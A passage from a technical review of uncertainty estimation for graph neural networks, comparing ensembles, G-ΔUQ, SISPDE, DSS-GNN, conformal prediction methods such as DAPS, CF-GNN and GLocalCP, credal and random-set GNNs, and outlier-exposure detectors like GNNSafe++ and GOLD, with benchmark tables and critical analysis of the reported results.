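| Cora, left-out classes | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Amazon-Photo, left-out classes | 97.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Coauthor-CS, left-out classes | 97.2 | 97.3 | 95.0 |
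| Cora, random graph | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Twitch, other regions | 66.8 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv, later years | 71.1 | 66.3 | 67.7 |

Ensembles detect left-out classes well here, but so does a single network. The score is the energy of the averaged logits, smoothed over neighbours as in GNNSafe, so it doesn't measure disagreement. These results are therefore compatible with epistemic collapse, and they don't show that disagreement detects new classes. Even on Twitch, where its AUROC was higher, the ensemble missed 94% of the OOD users at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID users, compared with 76% for GNNSafe.

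### Random anchors: G-ΔUQ

G-ΔUQ, proposed by Trivedi and colleagues, gets several predictions from one network by changing its input. Instead of a node's features $x$, the network receives the pair $(x - c,\ c)$, where $c$ is a random vector called an anchor. The pair contains the same information about $x$ whatever the anchor. During training, the network learns to make the same prediction for a node across many anchors. It has not learned this consistency for unfamiliar nodes, so its predictions for them may change with the anchor.

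For node classification, the anchors come from a normal distribution fitted to the training features. At test time, the network runs once with each of ten anchors, using the same anchor for all nodes. The method combines the average prediction $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ into $\mu(1-\sigma)$, so an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.72.

The main test on a citation graph uses the Cora data in the GOOD benchmark, which is CoraFull split by the number of links each node has. The test also includes two per-node calibrators, CaGCN and GATS, under shift. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percent on the shifted test nodes. All the calibrators were trained on in-distribution nodes. ETS extends temperature scaling, and the spline method fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy.

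| Calibrator | Concept shift: ordinary GNN | Concept shift: G-ΔUQ | Covariate shift: ordinary GNN | Covariate shift: G-ΔUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 13.0 | 34.8 | 14.1 |
| ETS | 30.1 | 11.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 |
| CaGCN | 13.5 | 12.8 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| GATS | 18.5 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 30.8 |
| Spline | 8.0 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 9.8 |

Without any calibrator, G-ΔUQ cut ECE by more than half. Its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.8% under covariate shift, which explains some of the improvement. But a spline fitted to an ordinary GNN did better than G-ΔUQ alone under concept shift and almost as well under covariate shift. Adding GATS to G-ΔUQ roughly doubled its ECE. Combining G-ΔUQ with a spline gave the best results, but a user without labels from the shifted data could not know that in advance.

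For whole graphs, Trivedi and colleagues apply the anchors to a hidden layer or to the final summary of the graph. In the size-shift test, they trained on the smaller half of the graphs in three molecule and protein datasets and tested on the largest tenth. Some version of G-ΔUQ had the best accuracy and ECE for every dataset and network, but the best layer varied, so part of this advantage depends on choosing the right layer.

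Better calibration didn't always mean better detection. With softmax confidence as the score, G-ΔUQ trained from scratch had a lower AUROC than the ordinary network on four of eight shifts. On the covariate shift of one synthetic dataset, its AUROC was 33%, against 47% for the ordinary network.

Small heterophilic graphs also seem to be a problem. In the tests that accompany DSS-GNN, G-ΔUQ classified 9% of nodes correctly on Texas, a graph with 183 nodes and five classes, while a plain GCN reached 64%.

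### Noise between the layers

Another family of models adds random noise during message passing. These models treat the layers of a GNN as steps in time, over which information spreads through the graph like heat. With noise, the change in the node representations $H$ over a short time is

$$dH = f(H)\,dt + g(H)\,dW$$

where $W$ is random noise that accumulates over time. Because $W$ varies across nodes as well as over time, this is a stochastic partial differential equation. Running it several times gives several predictions for each node.

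How the noise at different nodes is related matters. An earlier model, GNSD, uses the graph Laplacian as the covariance. Its entries are negative for linked nodes and zero for unlinked ones, so linked nodes receive opposing noise and unlinked nodes receive unrelated noise. Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, replace it with the Matérn covariance,

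$$K = \left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} + \Delta\right)^{-\nu}$$

where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, and $\nu$ and $\kappa$ control the smoothness and range. In a chain of three nodes with $\nu = 1$ and $\kappa^2 = 2$, neighbours have a correlation of 0.45 and the two ends have a correlation of 0.2. Under GNSD, these would be −0.71 and 0.

Xu and Markovich found that graphs where a neighbour's class reveals little about a node's own class needed a small $\nu$. They attribute this to a small $\nu$ linking the uncertainty of distant nodes, but the formula suggests otherwise when $\kappa$ is fixed. For two linked nodes with $\kappa^2 = 2$, the correlation is 0.15 at $\nu = 0.1$, 0.50 at $\nu = 1$ and 0.69 at $\nu = 5$, while the variance falls from 1.1 to 0.0002. A small $\nu$ therefore gives strong, nearly independent noise, which may be what helps on such graphs.

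The model, SISPDE, had a higher AUROC than GNNSafe and GNSD on the left-out classes of all three citation graphs tested:

| Graph | GNNSafe | GNSD | SISPDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7 | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| PubMed | 76.3 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| CiteSeer | 76.5 | 82.4 | 85.4 |

Xu and Markovich report that their method ranks first or second in 71 of 72 comparisons, covering eight graphs, three shifts and three metrics, but four of the FPR95 values in their table rank third or lower. The main comparison doesn't include dropout or an ensemble, so it can't show whether this kind of noise is better than simpler ways to get several predictions. They also withhold one class on Minesweeper, Tolokers and Questions, which have only two classes each, and AUROC on these graphs was only 62% to 68%.

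Much of the gain may come from connecting the right nodes rather than from noise. In a further experiment, Xu and Markovich used the Matérn covariance to rewire the graph, removing links between nodes with low covariance and adding them between nodes with high covariance. An ordinary GCN without noise then improved from 49% to 65% on Tolokers and from 53% to 65% on Roman-empire, compared with 68% and 69% for SISPDE.

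### DSS-GNN: an ensemble in one pass

DSS-GNN, from September 2026, makes every node's representation a function of one shared random number $\omega$ with a standard normal distribution. With two terms beyond the mean, a node's logits are

$$z(\omega) = Z_0 + Z_1\,\omega + Z_2\,\frac{\omega^2-1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The network learns the coefficients $Z_0$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for every node. It evaluates the formula at four fixed values of $\omega$ instead of random draws, then takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. This works like an ensemble of four models that share all their weights. "Doubly spectral" refers to the method's two expansions, one over patterns on the graph and one over $\omega$.

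*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* reports the lowest Brier score on all 14 datasets tested, without any shift or later calibration. Here are five of them, two of which are heterophilic:

| Dataset | Plain GCN | Dropout | Ensemble | G-ΔUQ | DSS-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.207 |
| CiteSeer | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.317 | 0.433 | 0.308 |
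| PubMed | 0.216 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.156 |
| Roman-empire | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| Questions | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.053 |

The ensemble column supports Vieira and colleagues. Ensembling never improved the GCN's Brier score by more than 0.008 on any of the 14 datasets.

DSS-GNN's large advantage on Roman-empire comes from graph filters that suit heterophily and has little to do with uncertainty, since its score there is 0.298 with the $\omega$ terms switched off. On CiteSeer, the $\omega$ terms improve the score from 0.427 to 0.308, but the version without them classifies only 65% of papers correctly, compared with 80% for a plain GCN. On Cora, DSS-GNN's lead over the GCN is smaller than the variation between runs.

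Predictions made with different values of $\omega$ also barely differ. Training penalises the size of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and averaging the predictions gives a different class from the mean logits $Z_0$ on at most 0.21% of test nodes. The $\omega$ terms seem to help by changing what the network learns, not by making predictions disagree at test time.

For OOD detection, DSS-GNN uses only the energy of $Z_0$, smoothed over neighbours, so disagreement plays no part there either. A hybrid version, which adds DSS-GNN to an ordinary GCN, had a higher AUROC than the ensemble on Cora's random graph (94.3%), Cora's left-out classes (94.1%) and Twitch (95.8%). However, the hybrid was trained with outlier examples, and the ensemble was not. The standalone version, trained without such examples, beat GNNSafe on only one of ten tests, Cora's left-out classes. On Twitch its AUROC was 52%, close to chance.

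The hybrid also had the best accuracy in seven concept-shift tests from GOOD. On Cora split by link count, for example, it reached 62.7%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training. These tests measured accuracy, not calibration, so they don't show whether the hybrid's Brier scores would stay low under a shift.

### What each method costs

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | one network | about 20 passes |
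| Ensemble | five networks | five passes |
| Bayesian GNN | one network with a distribution for each weight | several passes |
| G-ΔUQ, node classification | one network with a wider input | ten passes |
| SISPDE | one network with noise at every time step | several noisy runs |
| DSS-GNN | one network, 1.1 to 2.9 times as slow per epoch | one pass |

G-ΔUQ can take much less compute when classifying whole graphs. If the anchors enter only at the final classifier, one can freeze a trained GNN and train only that classifier.

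The computation for SISPDE's exact covariance grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Xu and Markovich avoid it on large graphs with a polynomial approximation, but still list scaling as future work. Two extra terms slowed DSS-GNN by a factor of 2.9 on Cora and only 1.1 on ogbn-arxiv, where memory use rose by a factor of 2.3.

Vieira and colleagues suggest training several networks and keeping the one that does best on validation data, since a good single run sometimes came close to the full ensemble. Training takes as much computation as it does for an ensemble, but prediction needs only a single pass.

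## Predicting sets instead of single probabilities

An ensemble still outputs one probability per class, and nothing guarantees that its 90% predictions are right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained classifier into a set of classes, such as "statistics or genetics", that contains the true class at a rate the user chooses. This guarantee holds for any model, but it depends on an assumption about the data that distribution shift usually breaks.

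### Split conformal prediction

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled nodes that played no part in training. These are the calibration nodes. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each calibration node a score that is high if the model considered its true class unlikely. The simplest score is 1 minus the predicted probability of that class.
2. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold, where $1-\alpha$ is the target rate.
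3. For a test node, compute the score of every class and output all the classes that do not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration nodes and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. Suppose that score is 0.85. A class then enters the set if its probability is at least 0.15:

| Predicted probabilities | Set |
|---|---|
| 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | first class |
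| 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | first two classes |
| 0.36 / 0.33 / 0.31 | all three classes |
| seven classes at 0.14 each | empty |

The 90th score is the right cutoff if the test node is no different from the 99 calibration nodes. In that case, when all 100 scores are sorted together, the test node's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The set contains the true class when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

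Any model can produce prediction sets with 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets contain the true class. A model that guesses at random among seven classes would do so with sets of 6.3 classes on average. Researchers therefore compare the set sizes of methods that reach the target coverage.

The empty set in the table is an artifact of the simple score. Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks*, note that this score tends to cover easy nodes too often and hard ones too rarely. They build on adaptive prediction sets (APS), which score each class by adding up the probabilities from the most likely class down to that class. Classes with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 therefore have scores of 0.67, 0.91 and 1.00.

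### What the guarantee covers

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration nodes and the test node. For a particular draw of 99 calibration nodes, the coverage on a large test set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration nodes, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all nodes, not to each node or group of nodes. If 80% of papers cite mostly their own field and the sets cover 97.5% of them, coverage of the remaining 20% can be as low as 60% and the average is still 90%. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that on Cora, with a 95% target, ordinary APS sets covered only 78% of the worst-covered group of papers with similar PageRank.

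*Conformal Prediction* (Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024) describes how computing a separate threshold for each class can guarantee coverage for each class. This leaves fewer calibration nodes per threshold. At a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine calibration nodes has no valid threshold, so it must appear in every set.

### Exchangeability on a graph

The rank argument requires the calibration and test nodes to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but linked nodes are not independent, and a GNN mixes their features.

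Huang and colleagues proved that coverage can still hold in the transductive setting. The GNN uses the features and links of the calibration and test nodes but none of their labels, and its output does not depend on the order of the nodes. Each node's score is therefore the same whichever nodes are used for calibration. If those nodes are chosen at random, their scores are a random sample of all the scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues proved a similar result in the same year.

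The training nodes play no part in this argument, so they can come from a different population. A library could train a model on old papers and still get valid sets for new ones, provided it labels a random sample of the new papers for calibration. The shifts that matter are those between calibration and test:

- **Time splits.** If the model is worse on later papers, their true classes get higher scores, and more of these exceed a threshold set on earlier papers.
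- **New nodes.** Nodes that arrive after calibration change their neighbours' representations, so the old calibration scores no longer match the graph. This happens even if the new nodes come from the same population.
- **Left-out classes.** No set can contain a class that the model does not know, so coverage for these nodes is zero. If a fifth of the test nodes belong to new classes and the sets cover 90% of the rest, overall coverage is 72%.

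Distribution shift can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration and test scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If the distance is 0.1, prediction sets with a 90% target still have at least 80% coverage. But measuring the distance requires labels from the test distribution, which could be used to recalibrate instead.

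### Smaller sets: DAPS and CF-GNN

Diffused adaptive prediction sets (DAPS), from Zargarbashi and colleagues, average each node's scores with those of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_v$:

$$\hat{s}(v, y) = (1-\lambda)\,s(v, y) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{N}_v|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_v} s(u, y)$$

This method applies GNNSafe's averaging to one score per class. Suppose a paper's scores for three classes are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, and its neighbours all have 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new scores are 0.35, 0.80 and 0.85, so a prediction set that admits scores below 0.7 contains one class instead of two. The threshold also changes, because the calibration scores are averaged the same way. The averaging preserves exchangeability because it treats all nodes alike.

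With a GCN on CoraML, DAPS shrank the average set by 0.50 classes compared with APS, and the share of nodes whose set contained only the correct class rose by 9 percentage points. DAPS made almost no difference on PubMed and gave no significant gain on ogbn-arxiv, which is less homophilous. *Similarity-Navigated Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduces SNAPS, which extends the averaging to nodes with similar features.

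CF-GNN, from Huang and colleagues, instead trains a second GNN on the class probabilities of the first. Each training step imitates the conformal procedure on held-back labelled nodes, using smooth versions of the quantile and the cut-off, and adjusts the second GNN to make the sets smaller. Average set sizes at a 95% target, with a GCN:

| Graph | APS | CF-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.80 | 1.76 |
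| CiteSeer | 3.86 | 0.99 |
| PubMed | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| Coauthor-CS | 7.79 | 2.95 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 3.11 | 1.16 |

An average of 0.99 on CiteSeer means that at least 1% of the sets are empty.

Huang and colleagues also built sets without a guarantee, by adding classes until their calibrated probabilities summed to more than 95%. With temperature scaling, CaGCN or GATS, these sets contained the true class for only about 90% of PubMed papers. On Cora, after they adjusted the level so that GATS covered 95%, its sets averaged 1.82 classes, close to CF-GNN's 1.76. Much of the improvement from 3.80 therefore probably comes from correcting under-confidence, which spreads probability over many classes and makes APS sets larger. Bahi suggests combining a corrected temperature with conformal sets.

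Later gains on Cora are small. *Residual Reweighted Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, with a GCN and coverage of 94% to 95%, prediction sets average 1.71 classes for DAPS and 1.63 for both CF-GNN and its own method, RR-GNN.

There is much less evidence on social graphs. For Twitch, Huang and colleagues predicted a number for each user instead of a class. Coverage was 96% at a 95% target, and CF-GNN shortened the intervals by only 1.4%. They chose the calibration and test users at random, so the experiment did not test distribution shift.

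### Graphs that grow in random order

*Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) deals with graphs that gain new nodes over time. If any node is equally likely to arrive at any time, new arrivals affect calibration and test nodes in the same way. The paper's method, NodeEx, therefore recomputes the calibration scores on the current graph before each prediction, which restores the coverage guarantee.

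Real graphs are sparse, but this model of growth can only produce dense or empty graphs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore also consider graphs that grow by one random link at a time. A paper with many links is then more likely to be a calibration node, so their method EdgeEx weights each calibration node by 1 divided by its number of links.

The table shows how far coverage was from the 90% target, in percentage points. "Old scores" means that the calibration scores were never updated.

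| Graph | Random nodes: old scores | Random nodes: NodeEx | Random links: old scores | Random links: NodeEx | Random links: EdgeEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 5.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| CiteSeer | 4.2 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PubMed | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Coauthor-CS | 4.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 2.7 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The old scores led to coverage above 90%, so the sets were larger than necessary. The guarantee holds only if users decide when to predict a node before they see its set.

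A citation graph doesn't grow in random order, because a paper from 2020 cannot arrive before one from 2010. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that real graphs may violate both of their assumptions. Weighting calibration nodes by their similarity to the test node can limit the effect of these violations. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (Clarkson, 2023) introduces NAPS, which weights calibration nodes by their closeness to the test node in the network. NAPS fails for many nodes when labels are scarce. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran it on CoraML with 5.2% of the nodes for calibration, 79% of the test nodes had no calibration node among their neighbours, and NAPS gave them no prediction set.

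### Coverage when nodes arrive over time

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes NCPNet, a method for temporal graphs, whose links, features and labels all change over time. Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026), in *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, tested a different approach, GLocalCP, on streams of nodes. They trained a GNN on about 10% of each graph and froze it, used the first 200 arrivals for calibration, and then predicted the other nodes one at a time. Papers in ogbn-arxiv arrived in order of publication year, and nodes in the other graphs arrived in random order.

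GLocalCP adjusts its threshold $q$ after every prediction, once the true label is known:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(\text{miss} - \alpha)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the set did not contain the true class and 0 if it did, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 90% target and $\eta = 0.05$, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits. A local version of this correction applies to nodes with similar representations. The method also allows larger sets for nodes whose predictions vary more under dropout.

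Coverage at a 90% target and average set size were:

| Graph | Classes | NAPS | DAPS | SNAPS | GLocalCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 99.9%, 6.8 | 76.6%, 1.9 | 78.3%, 1.8 | 90.2%, 2.5 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 100%, 6.0 | 73.4%, 2.1 | 76.7%, 2.0 | 90.0%, 3.0 |
| PubMed | 3 | 100%, 3.0 | 83.0%, 1.0 | 85.2%, 1.0 | 90.0%, 1.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 40 | 100%, 40.0 | 86.5%, 6.2 | 86.1%, 6.1 | 90.0%, 10.6 |
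| Roman-empire | 18 | 100%, 18.0 | 76.4%, 5.4 | 76.2%, 4.9 | 90.0%, 5.4 |

DAPS's coverage fell short by 17 points on CiteSeer, where the order was random, and by less than 4 on ogbn-arxiv, the only graph with a real shift in time. So most of the shortfall probably comes from the growth of the graph or from how Xu and colleagues adapted a method for fixed graphs to a stream. It is also hard to predict whether coverage will be too low or too high, since outdated scores led to too much coverage in Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's tests.

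Xu and colleagues prove that GLocalCP's long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of nodes, even if the nodes aren't exchangeable. The method needs the true label after each prediction. That is realistic for forecasts whose outcomes are soon known, but a library that labels every new paper by hand has little need for a classifier. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the sets are useful, since a method that outputs every class 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would meet it too. On ogbn-arxiv, GLocalCP's sets contained more than a quarter of all the classes.

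### Credal GNNs

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually given by a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each class. Tolloso and Bacciu replace a GNN's last layer with one that outputs a midpoint $m_i$ and a half-length $h_i$ for each class instead of a single logit. A modified softmax turns these into bounds:

$$q_i^{L} = \frac{e^{m_i - h_i}}{e^{m_i - h_i} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{m_k + h_k}}, \qquad q_i^{U} = \frac{e^{m_i + h_i}}{e^{m_i + h_i} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{m_k - h_k}}$$

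If the midpoints are 1 for statistics and 0 for genetics, half-lengths of zero give the ordinary softmax probability of 0.73 for statistics, and half-lengths of 0.5 give a range from 0.50 to 0.88.

The highest entropy of any distribution in the set is the total uncertainty, and the lowest is the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part, which serves as an OOD score. In the example, the entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.50 and 0.53 bits at 0.88, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.47 bits. If the half-lengths were zero, it would be 0.

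The training loss has two terms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ln q^{U}_{y_n} \;-\; \frac{1}{\delta N}\sum_{n \in \text{hardest}} \ln q^{L}_{y_n}$$

Here $y_n$ is the true class of node $n$, and "hardest" means the share $\delta$ of training nodes with the largest loss on the lower bound. The upper-bound term widens the ranges, and the lower-bound term narrows them. The hardest training nodes are used as a proxy for a future shift. The loss includes no OOD nodes, so it doesn't directly train the model to widen its ranges for unfamiliar nodes.

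The full model, CredalLJ, feeds the new layer a node's representations from all of the GNN's layers, as JLDE does.

### Random-set GNNs

*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) presents RS-GNN, a model that can assign weight to groups of classes. For each group, RS-GNN outputs a belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supports the true class being in that group. The weight assigned to a pair itself, rather than to either class alone, is the pair's belief minus the beliefs of its two classes.

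Suppose the beliefs are 0.5 for statistics, 0.1 for genetics and 1 for the pair. This leaves a weight of 0.4 on the pair that is not assigned to either class. RS-GNN splits this weight equally for the final prediction, which gives 0.7 for statistics and 0.3 for genetics. The probability of statistics could lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and the width of that range, 0.4, is the epistemic score.

The network is trained to assign a belief of 1 to every group that contains the true class and 0 to every other group. Penalties discourage negative weights and weights that don't sum to 1. For a paper labelled statistics, the targets are 1 for statistics, 0 for genetics and 1 for the pair, so the pair's own weight should be $1 - 1 - 0 = 0$. A network that fits its targets perfectly therefore has a width of zero on every training node, and any width on unfamiliar nodes is a by-product of imperfect fit.

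With $C$ classes there are $2^C - 1$ groups, which is 127 for 7 classes and 32,767 for 15. When there are many classes, the model keeps all the single classes and only some of the larger groups. In an ablation on Cora and Roman-empire, a version with only single classes had the highest average AUROC, although its results varied more between runs. Without larger groups every width is zero, so that version must have detected OOD nodes from the entropy of its probabilities.

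### Results on homophilic and heterophilic graphs

Woodley and colleagues tested both kinds of model on nine graphs with left-out classes. Each cell gives two AUROC values in percent, one for the aleatoric score and one for the epistemic score. For RS-GNN, the aleatoric score is the entropy of its final probabilities and the epistemic score is the width.

| Graph | Homophilic | GNNSafe | Ensemble | CredalLJ | RS-GNN |
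|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | yes | 88.9 | 75.9 / 43.8 | 83.3 / 22.0 | 88.8 / 88.5 |
| Coauthor-CS | yes | 94.8 | 95.3 / 94.8 | 86.6 / 70.9 | 85.7 / 74.6 |
| Reddit2 | yes | 62.0 | 58.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 67.3 | 67.4 / 66.9 |
| Chameleon | no | 50.4 | 74.0 / 30.2 | 72.4 / 77.7 | 84.2 / 84.1 |
| Squirrel | no | 35.9 | 58.3 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 77.0 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
| arxiv-year | no | 35.3 | 58.2 / 65.5 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 70.2 / 69.4 |
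| snap-patents | no | 27.4 | 48.2 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 60.1 | 49.3 / 42.1 |
| Roman-empire | no | 50.3 | 46.5 / 55.4 | 31.5 / 65.7 | 69.6 / 69.4 |
| Amazon-ratings | no | 49.5 | 48.5 / 51.4 | 52.8 / 47.3 | 51.1 / 50.8 |

Predicting sets of probabilities helped most on heterophilic graphs. On each of them, the better of CredalLJ's two scores beat the better of the ensemble's two, though by only 0.3 points on arxiv-year. On Coauthor-CS, both set-based models scored well below the ensemble and GNNSafe.

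A user may not know which of a method's two scores to use. CredalLJ's epistemic score was far below chance on Cora, and its aleatoric score was far below chance on Roman-empire. RS-GNN's two scores were nearly equal on most graphs, so the width added little to the entropy. Some baseline results also look wrong. Woodley and colleagues may have reversed the sign of the energy score, because they list an AUROC of 12.6% for it on Cora, where Ma and colleagues measured 85.5%.

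Tolloso and Bacciu tuned the credal models for OOD detection on validation data that included OOD nodes, but tuned the ordinary GNNs for classification. The credal models classified in-distribution nodes less well. On Coauthor-CS, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% for a plain GNN and at best 75% for CredalLJ. On Reddit2, the scores were 79% and 27%, and on arxiv-year they were about the same.

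A test on road scenes, whose nodes are vehicles and pedestrians, casts more doubt on width as a sign of novelty. When Woodley and colleagues left out two classes of road user, the average width was 0.094 for familiar classes and 0.017 for the new ones, and the AUROC was 34%. The AUROC was 8% when they trained on one driving dataset and tested on another.

### Coverage guarantees and detection scores

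A conformal guarantee serves a different purpose from an OOD score. It concerns the coverage rate over many nodes and holds for any model as long as the nodes are exchangeable, but it doesn't identify the nodes whose sets are wrong. If the model gives a paper from a new field a probability of 0.97 for one familiar class, the conformal set contains only that class and doesn't show that the paper is unusual. A large set doesn't prove that a paper is from a new field either, since an ordinary paper between two fields also gets one.

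A node's OOD score comes with no guarantee, but the conformal quantile can add a limited one. Given the OOD scores of 99 familiar nodes, a threshold at the 95th smallest will flag about 5% of new familiar nodes, if they are exchangeable with the 99. This controls false alarms but not missed OOD nodes. The same method works for whole graphs.

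## What a detector is allowed to see: outlier examples, test nodes and tuning data

A conformal threshold needs familiar nodes that the model has not trained on. Detectors differ in what other data they need, so two methods in the same results table may have used quite different data. For example, the abstract of the GNNSafe paper by Wu and colleagues reports an AUROC up to 17.0% higher than that of earlier methods. The figure matches Cora's random-graph shift, where GNNSafe++, which trains with outlier examples, reached 90.6% and the best earlier method, GPN, reached 77.5%. GPN trained without outlier examples, and GNNSafe without them reached 87.5%, a relative gain of about 13%.

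### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure means adding examples from outside the ID population to the training data. GNNSafe++ adds a term, weighted by $\lambda$, to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i \in \text{ID}} \max(0,\,E_i - t_{\text{in}})^2 + \frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{j \in \text{outliers}} \max(0,\,t_{\text{out}} - E_j)^2$$

$E$ is a node's energy after averaging over neighbours. The loss pushes ID energies below the margin $t_{\text{in}}$ and outlier energies above the higher margin $t_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −5 and −1, an ID node at −3 contributes 4 to the loss and an outlier at −4 contributes 9. An ID node at −7 or an outlier at 0 contributes nothing.

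In principle this need not harm classification, because adding the same constant to all of a node's logits can move its energy to the right side of the margin without changing its class probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that such logits exist, but a network uses the same weights for every node and may be unable to produce them. In their tests, GNNSafe++ stayed within 0.3 points of GNNSafe's accuracy on Twitch and ogbn-arxiv. In a later comparison by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs*, GNNSafe++ classified 82% of in-distribution papers correctly on PubMed, against 91% for GNNSafe.

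The next table separates the effect of the outliers from that of propagation. Energy FT, an earlier method, trains with outliers in a similar way but does not use propagation. All values are AUROC in percent.

| | Outliers in training | Propagation | Twitch | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | no | no | 51.2 | 64.2 |
| GNNSafe | no | yes | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Energy FT | yes | no | 84.5 | 71.6 |
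| GNNSafe++ | yes | yes | 95.4 | 74.8 |

On Twitch, outlier examples improved detection about twice as much as propagation did. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID nodes, GNNSafe++ missed 34% of the OOD users, compared with 76% for GNNSafe. On ogbn-arxiv, the share of OOD papers missed fell only from 87% to 77%.

The training outliers were similar to the test outliers. On Twitch, the training outliers were users from the English-language network, and the test outliers came from other regional networks. On the Spanish network, GNNSafe alone had an AUROC of 49%, no better than guessing, while GNNSafe++, trained with the outliers, reached 95%. The model probably learned what distinguishes German-language users from users of other regional networks. That is useful if the next unfamiliar users also come from another region, but the result is little evidence that the model would detect, say,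 a new kind of automated account among the German-language users.

On ogbn-arxiv, the training outliers were papers from 2015 and 2016, published after the ID papers and before the test outliers. The gain was 3.9 points for papers from 2018 and 3.4 points for papers from 2020, so it shrank only slightly for the later papers.

Outliers helped much less on the synthetic shifts. Across the nine tests on Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, the largest gain was 3.1 points. In Cora's left-out-class test, three classes with 904 papers are ID and three with 986 papers are OOD. The remaining class of 818 papers probably served as the training outliers. AUROC was 92.80% without them and 92.75% with them, so a whole class of real outliers apparently did not help detect the other unknown classes.

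Cai and colleagues cite image experiments in which the benefit of outlier exposure depended on how similar the training outliers were to the test outliers. No one appears to have varied that similarity systematically on graphs.

### Generating outliers: GOLD

Real outliers are often unavailable, so several methods make their own. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GOLD*, generate them as hidden representations, which avoids having to invent a paper's words and citations. Training alternates between two steps:

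1. Freeze the GNN and train a generator to imitate the representations of ID nodes. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic representation by removing the noise in small steps. A simpler generator, a variational autoencoder, is faster.
2. Freeze the generator and train the GNN and a small detector network to give generated representations high energy and ID nodes low energy, while still classifying the ID nodes.

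The generated representations start out close to the ID ones, and the second step pulls the two apart. If the generator were not retrained, its outliers would soon be too easy to tell from ID nodes. Retraining it on the updated GNN brings them close again.

The table gives AUROC in percent from Wang and colleagues' paper. NODESAFE++ is NODESAFE with outlier exposure.

| Method | Training outliers | Twitch | Cora, mean of three shifts | ogbn-arxiv |
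|---|---|---|---|---|
| NODESAFE | none | 90.0 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
| GNNSafe++ | real | 95.4 | 93.0 | 74.8 |
| NODESAFE++ | real | 98.5 | 95.4 | 75.5 |
| GOLD, generator trained once | generated | 84.6 | 89.6 | 69.8 |
| GOLD | generated | 99.5 | 95.8 | 73.9 |
| GOLD with real outliers | real | 97.6 | 95.6 | 78.9 |

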